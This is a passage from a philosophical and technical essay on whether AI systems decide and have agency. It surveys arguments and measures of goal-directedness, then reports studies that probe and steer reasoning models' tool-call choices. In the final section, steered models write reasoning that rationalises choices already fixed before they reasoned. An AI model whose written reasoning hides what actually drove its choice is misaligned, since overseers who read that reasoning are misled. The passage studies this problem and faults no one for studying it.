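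The intentional stance works less well for language models than for people or animals. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a change of context easily modifies a model's beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If someone tells the booking agent that it is a reckless traveller who loves missing meetings, it may book the later train, and it is unclear whether it would then have a new aim or be acting a part. One answer is to attribute beliefs and aims to the agent during a particular task, without assuming that the underlying model has the same ones in every context. It could then be true that the agent wanted to arrive before noon, even though it would make no sense to say that the model wants to.

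### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not agents in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. The argument concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
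3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard their actions as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

"Intentionality" here means being about something. If a person sees a dog in the yard and thinks "There is a dog", the thought is about the dog and means something to that person. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned, whereas a person who thinks there is a dog when there is none has made a mistake. A commitment, in Keshet's sense, is something its owner can recognise as their own. Someone who intends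 to keep a promise can later see that they broke it and answer for that.

This argument's conclusion is about responsibility, but a system could decide things without being morally responsible for them. A dog may decide to chase a squirrel instead of coming when called, but few people would hold it morally responsible. List makes a similar point about great apes, which plausibly make choices but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Moor held that computers are causally responsible for their decisions, but not legally or morally. Someone could therefore accept all five of Keshet's steps and still say that the agent decided to book the 11.40 train.

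Keshet's title goes further, and so does the defence of the fourth step. That defence denies that language models deliberate or respond to reasons at all. If that is right, they would also fail most accounts of deciding. Keshet has two main grounds for this denial, one about where the meaning of a model's outputs comes from and one about how the model produces them.

### Where meaning comes from

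Derived intentionality fits the credit model well. Its score of 0.20 is about the risk of default only because the lender uses it that way. An engineer could use the same formula, with the same arithmetic, to estimate a pump's risk of failure from the months since it was installed and the number of services it has missed. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises the same issue with a loan program that gives an applicant a score of 550. Something has to make that number represent creditworthiness.

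For language models, Keshet relies on two older arguments. John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could get their meaning if a system can define them only by other symbols, as in a dictionary written in a language the reader doesn't know. Keshet adds that models that also process images and sound tend to rely on text, so their connection to the world remains weak.

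Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reply that much of what people think also gets its meaning from elsewhere. In their example, Alex can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned a language in which other people had already given those words a meaning. They suggest that even her perceptual beliefs have the content they do because evolution shaped her senses. If getting meaning from outside ruled out having beliefs, people would have few beliefs or none.

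This reply works against only one of the two parts of Keshet's definition. Keshet says that an intrinsic state does not depend on outside interpretation and that it has meaning for the subject who has it. Alex's thought about quarks depends on other people's language, but it still means something to her. Keshet can say that a language model's states mean nothing to the model.

It is hard to tell, however, what would show that a state means something to a system. The ability to notice and correct a mistake might show it. The booking agent could misread 11.40 pm as 11.40 am, notice the error when the confirmation arrives, and cancel the ticket, which a thermometer could never do. Keshet would presumably answer that the agent only simulates recognising a mistake. If no behaviour could count as evidence, then "meaning for the subject" probably refers to conscious experience, and Keshet's argument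 about agency depends on an unresolved question about consciousness. List treats free will and consciousness as separate, which allows that a system could in principle choose without experiencing anything.

### Tokens and reasons

Keshet also argues that a language model samples its output token by token, and that a random draw involves no endorsement or commitment, though the resulting variation may look like choosing between alternatives. Keshet is right about the draw. If an agent books the early train on one run and the late one on another only because a random number changed, the random number, not the agent's reasons, explains the difference.

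But the randomness can be removed, and at temperature zero the booking agent may well book the same train. Keshet argues that statistical patterns govern the output where reasons should, so neither randomness nor its absence would make the output a decision. However, a system might respond to reasons by means of statistical patterns. Samuel's program evaluates moves by adding up numbers, so the fact that it adds up numbers doesn't show that it fails to evaluate moves.

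Cappelen and Dever call one version of this mistake the "Just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* dyed linen and cotton and has no value. They accept that a sceptic could add the premise that next-token prediction explains everything a language model does, but the sceptic would then have to show this without assuming that there is no understanding to explain.

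List explains how the two kinds of description can fit together. When someone raises their arm to vote, a complete account of their neurons would include the cause of the movement, but their intention to vote "yes" is a better explanation. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it even if many neurons had fired differently. List calls a state that meets both conditions a difference-making cause.

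The booking agent could be tested in the same way. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that someone words the woman's request in 100 different ways and runs the agent on each at temperature zero. It books the 11.40 train in 96 cases. The tester then changes the deadline to 2 pm, and the agent books the £45 train in 94 cases. The exact tokens and probabilities differ from run to run, but the deadline and a preference for the cheaper train explain the pattern across the runs. "It booked the 11.40 because the other train would arrive too late" is then a good explanation. It would be a bad one if listing the two trains in the opposite order changed the booking as often as changing the deadline did.

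A system that can be described in terms of tokens may therefore still have reasons, though the possibility of a higher-level description does not show that it does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* provides some relevant evidence. The researchers took the beginning of an agent's reasoning about one decision, inserted it into another, and then made the agent act. Its action followed the inserted reasoning, so the reasoning text affected the action in that setting. Editing the model's internal activity during the reasoning gave the researchers only limited control.

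List uses the same idea to explain how a deterministic system could have alternatives. At temperature zero, the exact input to the booking agent allows only one output. But the description "a traveller wants to arrive before noon and there are two trains" fits many exact inputs, some of which may lead to a different booking, so at that level more than one outcome is possible. A critic might object that anything has alternatives if we leave enough out of the description. A thermostat, for example, could turn the heating on or off if we don't mention the temperature. List answers that alternatives count only where the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent, so his argument again depends on whether treating the system as an agent explains more.

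### Keshet's replies

The first objection Keshet considers appeals to the intentional stance. Keshet replies that the stance is useful for prediction but cannot establish what a system is, and that treating a model as if it had beliefs does not make those beliefs meaningful to it. This reply assumes that having beliefs requires more than Dennett thinks, so it will not persuade anyone who agrees with him. It has more force against List, who takes good explanations as evidence of something beyond themselves and so has to show that the evidence is strong enough.

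Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does, whatever it is made of. For example, the belief that a train leaves at 7 am might be a state that results from reading a timetable and, combined with a desire to travel, makes someone get up early. Keshet answers that two systems can have the same inputs and outputs without both having states that are meaningful to them. Many functionalists would agree, because they also care about how a system's internal states affect one another, and matching outputs don't show that.

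Functionalism cannot settle whether language models have beliefs and desires until its supporters say which jobs those states must do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several versions of the theory to "language agents", which keep their beliefs and plans as written text and reason from them. These agents have beliefs and desires if all that matters is how a system is disposed to behave and think, but they may not if the system must be organised internally like a human being. So functionalists who agreed on how the booking agent works could still disagree about whether it wants to arrive before noon.

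Keshet accepts the compatibilist view that free actions may have ordinary causes, but argues that a model does not respond to reasons because its behaviour comes from statistical correlations. This contrast between correlations and reasons is weak, since a statistical system could pass the deadline test.

Keshet's example about promises is more persuasive. A model may generate a statement that people should keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without any way to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but a friend can remind them next week of what they said. Many chatbots can respond to such a reminder within a conversation, but without memory they carry nothing over to the next one. The booking agent might stick to the 11.40 train through three failed payments, and so have a commitment in the functional sense of *A Primer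 on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, but that would not make it able to answer later for choosing a bad train.

### Starting from what people observe

Cappelen and Dever think most of this debate starts in the wrong place. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks for the capital of France. They then add links between mental capacities that people accept in other cases: answering is an action, actions come from intentions, anything with intentions has goals, and anything that selects actions to reach its goals can reason. They conclude that language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". If so, an agent that books a train on request would have intentions, and it would be hard to deny that it also decides.

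They say that this is an argument from evidence, and that they are not functionalists. Seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is good evidence that Jones is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. They think Searle's thought experiment similarly shows at most that the evidence for a mind could be misleading. A critic has to name a particular feature that language models lack and show that having a mind requires it.

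The argument depends on people being very good at recognising minds. Cappelen and Dever point out that we almost never believe a tree is talking to us or mistake a person for an object. But we built that record among people, animals and trees. Developers train language models on human writing, which includes many of the signs by which we recognise a mind, so our record is weaker evidence that we judge these models correctly. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees that what chatbots write is meaningful, but adds that people's judgements about them reflect a tendency to see human traits in things that are not human.

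The links between capacities have a similar weakness. In people, correct answers, knowledge and intentions normally occur together, so one is good evidence of the others. A new kind of system might have one without the others. Cappelen and Dever reply that anyone who denies the links only for language models must explain why they should be treated differently. How the models are trained may be a reason, but it justifies caution without proving that the links fail.

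This argument is much weaker for the simpler systems. Cappelen and Dever infer knowledge from reliable answers to a variety of questions on a topic, but the credit model answers only one question and the checkers program only outputs moves.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that language models can choose goals. If someone shows ChatGPT a chess position and asks it to choose between playing to win and playing to lose, it can pick one and play accordingly. Critics may object that it chose only because someone asked, but Cappelen and Dever reply that people seldom select their interests in light of some further interest either. ChatGPT is more flexible here than the checkers program, whose goal Samuel fixed with a sign. But the person still sets the options, and it would take a test like the one with the deadline to show whether the model's stated reasons affected its choice.

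### Agency as something people attribute

On the accounts so far, whether a system decides depends on something in the system or its behaviour. Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that this is a mistake, because agency is a status that people give to one another and sometimes to things. It can change with the observer and the legal setting. They borrow the term "social licensing" from the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues, who study when people start treating an AI system as an agent. In one study that Timaite and Castelle cite, some people who had used a chatbot described it as agent-like in a questionnaire, and others did not.

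Timaite and Castelle also draw on linguistic anthropology. Some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", and in Samoan this marking can hint at whom a speaker sees as an agent. English makes it easier to hide who did something. They think companies have an interest in calling their products agents, because it may later help them shift blame for what those products do.

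On this view, the same credit model could be an agent in one branch of a bank, where staff tell customers that "the system refused you", and a calculator in another, where an officer signs every refusal. Samuel saw his program as carrying out a programmer's intentions and Moor saw it as a decision maker, and there need not be a fact about which of them was right. Formal measures of agency would also be misguided, because they treat agency as a quantity in the system when it depends on the people around the system.

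People disagree about which systems are agents, but that does not show that there is no fact about the system for them to be right or wrong about. People once disagreed about whether whales were fish, too. The view that there is no such fact also makes one of Timaite and Castelle's own concerns harder to express. If a company calls a fixed cut-off an "autonomous agent" to avoid blame, they can object that the label lets the company escape accountability, but they cannot as easily say that the label is false because a cut-off does not weigh considerations. Dennett can say this, because he thinks an attribution is justified only if it helps predict something.

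Attribution does explain what Moor called the power to decide. If the woman told the booking agent to ask before spending money, its choice of train is only a suggestion until she approves it, whereas if she let it pay, the same choice books her a seat. Her permission changes what the agent's output counts as, but not whether the agent compared the trains.

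## Can agency be tested for?

Some researchers have proposed criteria for agency that an observer could check, rather than relying on intuition, though Timaite and Castelle think formal measures of agency are misguided. Some criteria concern how a system learned, others what it would do if its actions had different effects, and others how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it has a goal. They all concern agency in a minimal sense, in which an agent is a system whose outputs are directed at an aim. A mouse can be an agent in this sense, and meeting the criteria would not show that a system is conscious or morally responsible.

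### Learning from consequences

Fred Dretske, who distinguished triggering from structuring causes, thought that behaviour is action only if the system learned it in a certain way. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of some type that are correlated with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in such a state.
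3. It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the reward connects that state to pecking. If the state had not been a sign of pellets, pecking in response to it would have brought no reward. On Dretske's account, the state now amounts to a belief that there are red pellets ahead, and this belief controls the pecking. A thermostat also has a state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. Evolution made the connection in the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Neither learned its response, so on his account neither acts. Dennett asked why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin accepts Dretske's view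 that it does, but admits that this needs more justification.

Butlin's own objection is that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. As it trained on labelled examples, some pattern of activity in the network came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. The credit model would also meet them, since training set its parameters so that its weighted sum would correlate with the risk of default.

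Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they make possible later. The learning must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback over a series of exchanges with the environment. AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so AlexNet cannot learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

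Reinforcement learning can meet this requirement. Butlin explains how with Q-learning, a method that helped a system reach human-level performance on Atari video games. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

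Here R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive error means things look better than the system had estimated.

In Butlin's example, a system in situation s1 can take action a3, which may earn more at once, or action a2, which leads to situation s2. From s2, action a4 leads to a high reward. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a3 earns 2 and ends the game, a2 earns nothing, and a4 earns 10 and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error to the old estimate. The system tries a2 and then a4 three times:

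| Attempt | Error for a2 | New estimate for a2 | Error for a4 | New estimate for a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

On the first attempt, the system learns only that a4 is good. On the second, a2 again brings no reward, but it leads to a situation where the best action has an estimate of 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for a2 rises to 2.25, which is more than a3 is worth. The system will now choose a2 over a3, although a2 has never brought a reward. Samuel's checkers program learned in a similar way, by using the score of a later position to correct that of an earlier one, so it seems to qualify as an agent too.

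A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not qualify as an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces. A robot programmed with an efficient route through a maze doesn't qualify either, because it has learned nothing. A game-playing system whose parameters no longer change is still an agent, in Butlin's view, because its past learning still explains its moves.

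Language models are harder to classify because developers train them in stages. While a model learns to predict text, the next word comes from the document whatever the model predicted, so its outputs do not affect its inputs. Butlin concludes that a base model is not an agent, even though software feeds the model's outputs back to it as inputs when people use it.

Whether later reinforcement learning makes the model an agent depends partly on what counts as one output. If a whole reply is one output, training on separate questions is like learning which slot machine pays best, because no output affects the next input. If each token is an output, it becomes part of the next input, and the model can learn to write a line of working because that line helps it reach a correct answer. The second description is closer to how the model runs, and it makes the training resemble a method that credits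 each action with all the reward that followed it, which Butlin accepts as sufficient for agency. A booking agent would qualify more clearly if it had been trained on whole tasks, in which each search changed what it read next.

A developer could record the booking agent's behaviour and train a second model to imitate it by supervised learning, much as companies train small models on the output of larger ones. Both might book the same trains and give the same reasons, but by Butlin's criterion only the first would be an agent. Butlin accepts this awkward consequence, and argues that in the imitator's case, instrumental value explains only where the training examples came from. However, knowing that the imitator is not an agent does little to help a customer predict what it will do when a train is cancelled. Its history may be a clue, but the customer would learn more by testing it on a cancellation.

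### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a criterion that requires such experiments. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A company that sets its price to maximise profit is one, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

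In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can set off to the left or the right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that sets off to the right can find the cheese by going right when the cheese is there, or by sliding left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is

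0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and its chance if it sets off to the left is 0.30. An experimenter can now change the ice or the cheese and give the mouse enough trials to notice.

| World | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | Chance if it sets off left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
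| Ice usually reverses the mouse (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that follows the last column is adapting to the consequences of its choice. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does just as well in the first world, but it fails the test when the experimenter changes only one thing.

Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear wherever the mouse goes, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. In this model, getting the cheese has no further effect that could explain the mouse's behavior, so the method identifies the cheese as the goal.

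Whether a simpler device passes can depend on whether the tester includes the people who made it. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in cold weather. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent. They do not, in general, count the trained system with fixed parameters, though Butlin does. The lender in the first section moved its cut-off when defaults became less costly, but the credit model stayed the same, so the model passes only when it is tested together with the lender.

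A language model with fixed parameters may do better, because people can tell it what has changed. If a notice says the £62 train will now arrive at 2 pm, the booking agent can look for another train without retraining. A stricter test would use a change that the agent's training probably didn't cover, such as a website on which the "cancel" button confirms a booking and the "confirm" button cancels it. An agent that had only learned to press "confirm" would fail, like the clockwork mouse.

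This approach can also expose goals that designers did not intend. Researchers had suggested making a recommendation system pursue the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such user models from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the proposal was supposed to remove.

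The method requires someone to choose the relevant variables and then change each one under controlled conditions, which is much easier in a simulation than in a bank. It can also misidentify agents, treating a person and a robot assistant as one agent when they share exactly the same goal.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

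MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | information) − log(1/n) ) ]

The system's policy, π, gives the probability of each choice in each situation. D is a choice, n is the number of options, and π* is a model of how something with the assumed goal would choose, given the information it has. The first logarithm scores the model's prediction of the choice, and the second scores a random guess. Σ adds up the differences over all the system's choices, and E averages the total over the system's actual behavior.

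The observer should not assume that the system is good at reaching its goal. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, because this policy adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. "Max" means that the observer uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and heads towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse assigns a probability of 0.8 to its heading towards the cheese, and the model's average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always heads towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random has a goal-directedness of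 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the location of the cheese predicts its movements just as well. The measure shows how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, so easy goals usually give lower scores. In one simulated grid experiment, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three did, although the score rose slightly with a fourth.

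MEG is a matter of degree, and some very simple systems score high on it. If the credit model's scores are calibrated, a rule that approves exactly the loans with a positive expected profit is perfectly predictable from the goal of making a profit, and would get the maximum score of 0.69 for each applicant. List's stricter test would still exclude the rule, because List compares the goal with the best mechanical explanation, while MacDermott and colleagues compare it with random guessing. A high MEG score therefore shows that the refusals serve a goal, but not whether the goal belongs to the rule or only to the lender.

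The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If the goal can refer to the system's own actions, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because an observer can suppose that its goal was to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. Arrival times and prices would be better choices for the booking agent, but an observer who left out prices would not discover that it prefers cheap trains.

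Low scores are ambiguous as well, because a system may have a goal and be bad at reaching it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way through mazes written as text. When it needed a key to unlock a door, it succeeded in all 100 attempts. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. These results could mean either that the model has a weak desire for keys or that keys distract it from its only goal.

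Arghal and colleagues therefore looked inside the model with probes, small classifiers trained to detect particular facts from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. Such evidence helps distinguish an agent with a mistaken map from one with no goal. It does not by itself show that the model is trying to reach the goal, since a system could represent a location without aiming to reach it.

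Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. In one example, a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese. The mouse scores zero on MEG, however hungry it is, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. This is a problem only if a score of zero is taken as proof that the mouse has no goal, and MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean there is none.

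Deciding how precisely to describe the goal is more difficult. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and in all three cases it would take the same path through the same maze. An experimenter could test the last possibility by putting yellow soap in one corner, but some finer distinction would always remain. People's goals are often vague too. The woman who wants to reach Edinburgh before noon may never have considered whether she would mind arriving at 11.59, but she plainly does not want the train that arrives at 1.10 pm. Observers can therefore rule out some goals even when the details of the actual goal are vague.

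Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier that received only the networks' parameters could not predict which task each one had learned. The result is a good reason to doubt that goals can be read directly off parameters, but it is weaker evidence against the probes in the maze experiment, which measured the model's activity while it worked on a known task.

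### Intention in a car accident

After a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, investigators may want to know whether the car was trying to. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes two measures for such cases, building on an earlier paper with several colleagues, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023). To use them, investigators need a simulation in which they can calculate the probability of a collision under the car's own policy (P), and the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy they consider realistic (P_max and P_min).

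agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose that, from a certain point, the chance of a collision would be 30% with the most dangerous driving, 10% with the safest, and 25% with the car's own policy. Agency is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the intention quotient is (0.25 − 0.10)/0.20 = 0.75. A quotient near 1 suggests that the car behaved as if it were aiming for a collision, but the evidence is weak when agency is low, because no way of driving would have made much difference. "Agency" here means the amount of control over one outcome, so measuring it does not show whether the car is an agent at all.

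In the thesis's main test, the road was slippery and a parked truck hid the pedestrian. The car had an intention quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18. Cano Córdoba required at least 0.75 and 0.5 respectively to find evidence of intention, so the first verdict was insufficient evidence, even though Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. The next step in the procedure is to examine similar scenarios, for example with a less slippery road or a visible pedestrian, to find out what the car does when it has more control.

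Varying the scenario also helps to distinguish a goal from a side effect. A car whose only goal is to arrive quickly may also have a high intention quotient, because fast driving makes collisions more likely. To tell the two apart, investigators would need situations in which the fastest route does not lead towards the pedestrian.

The results also depend on which policies count as realistic. Cano Córdoba excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. Including a policy under which the car hardly ever moves could lower the minimum possible risk and so increase the measured agency, even if the real car drove the same way.

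### Drawing the boundary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices made by the observer. They start from a common account on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system has each property depends on a choice the observer has to make first, and they call these choices a reference frame.

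When a person uses a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the agent or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. An observer could also say that a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of outputting 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so someone has to decide which goals are meaningful. A fixed policy can count as adaptive because its output varies with its input, or as not adaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input.

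The other researchers accept much of this. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model, and MacDermott and colleagues say their score depends on this too. Similarly, the result of applying Butlin's criterion to a language model may depend on whether one output is taken to be a token or a whole reply.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choice arbitrary, but agency can depend on a frame without the choice of frame being arbitrary. Speed also depends on a reference frame. A passenger walking to the front of a train may be moving at 3 miles an hour relative to the seats and 103 relative to the track, and both figures are matters of fact. Similarly, once an experimenter has drawn the boundary around the mouse and decided to move the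 cheese, the result depends on what the mouse does.

The reason for asking usually favours one frame over another. An engineer who plans to alter a heater needs to know whether the thermostat will adapt by itself, and should leave its designers out of the system being tested. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank's refusals will change when defaults cost the lender less should include the lender. "The model does not adapt" and "the bank adapts" can both be true because they describe different systems. Saying that a model is or isn't an agent is therefore incomplete without specifying the system, the goal and the changes being considered.

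A company could still choose a convenient boundary after seeing the results. To prevent this, investigators can fix the boundary and the goal before the test, much as Cano Córdoba recommends that everyone involved agree on the thresholds beforehand. Investigators can also check whether other reasonable choices give the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard, despite their doubts, accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear and use the measures in suitable settings. If the booking agent changes trains whenever the timetable makes it late, it does so whether or not the tester counts its search software as part of the agent.

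## Is a language model's answer settled before it writes its reasons?

The booking agent decides in Moor's broad sense only if its written comparison of the trains affects which one it books. But its choice of the £62 train could have been settled before it started writing.

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Three claims about their answers are easy to confuse:

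- The answer is predictable: an observer can guess it better than chance.
- The answer is represented: the model's activations carry information about that answer, and not just about something that tends to go with it.
- The answer is settled: a state inside the model fixes it, so changing that state would change the answer, but changing the reasoning that follows would not.

An internal commitment is an answer that is settled before the model writes its reasons, so that nothing it writes in them would change the answer. Similarly, a waiter may predict that a regular customer will order fish because she usually does, and she may arrive intending to order it, but her order is settled only if nothing on the menu would change it.

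### Reading a choice before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether models choose to call a tool. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with about four and nine billion parameters. Each request came from one of two collections, When2Call or BFCL, and included a list of tools. A tool suited some requests, but the model did better to reply to others without one.

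The researchers ran the models and recorded their activations at several points, including just before the first token of reasoning. They labelled each recording with what the model went on to do. Then they trained a probe that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability, as the credit model does with its inputs. In a made-up example with two activations instead of thousands, the probe multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −1:

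| Request | Activations | Weighted sum | Probability of a tool call | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 2 | 0.88 | Called a tool |
| B | 5, 1 | 4 | 0.98 | Called a tool |
| C | 1, 2 | −1 | 0.27 | Did not |
| D | 1, 4 | −3 | 0.05 | Did not |

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5, and the probe in the table scores 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues' best probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both collections before the models had written any reasoning. The scores dipped early in the reasoning and were close to 1 by the end.

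The probe's reading of the choice before the reasoning matched its reading at the end more than 80% of the time. If each reading were "tool" for 57% of requests and the two were unrelated, they would match about 51% of the time. So the early reading is informative, but it differed from the later one for up to one request in five.

These results show that the choice is predictable. They are weaker evidence that the model represents it, because the request itself contains a lot of information about the choice. Some requests came with an empty list of tools, and a probe that detected only the empty list would correctly predict that the model would not call a tool.

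*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) has a similar problem. It reports that after a model had written four tokens of reasoning, a probe could predict with 76% accuracy whether the model would solve a maths problem. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Predicting success on every easy problem and failure on every hard one would also be right about 76% of the time. The probe did detect more than which half a problem came from, since it also beat chance within each half. But it predicted whether the answer would be correct, not what the answer would be.

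### Changing the choice by steering

To test whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers can change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. In the made-up example, the activations average 4 and 1 when the model calls a tool, and 1 and 3 when it does not. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives a direction of 3 and −2. Adding this direction to the activations is called steering. For a request with activations of 1 and 3, it changes them to 4 and 1 and raises the probe's estimate from 0.12 to 0.95. Subtracting the direction steers the model the other way.

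Esakkiraja and colleagues added or subtracted 4, 8 or 12 times the difference between the averages, and up to 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. These are large changes, since adding the difference once is enough to move one average to the other. At the strongest setting, steering changed the following shares of choices:

| Model | Requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
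| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 7% to 79%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed none of the choices.

Some unrelated pushes do change a model's answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, pushed five small models in random directions as they answered questions with two options. Strong pushes changed up to about half of the answers, as would happen if the models had started guessing. Steering along the probe's direction still changed more answers than random pushes of the same size, and the difference was clearest in the larger models.

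In one of Esakkiraja and colleagues' examples, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that it cannot play songs and tells the user so. When the researchers steer it towards tool calls, it notes that the request is about music and not volume, suggests that the user may mean the volume tool, and sets the volume to 100. The steered reasoning looks like an excuse for a choice that the researchers forced on the model.

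Steering the model away from tool calls also produced excuses. In one example, a user asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The model had a suitable search tool and would normally have used it. With steering, it wrote at length about whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more details.

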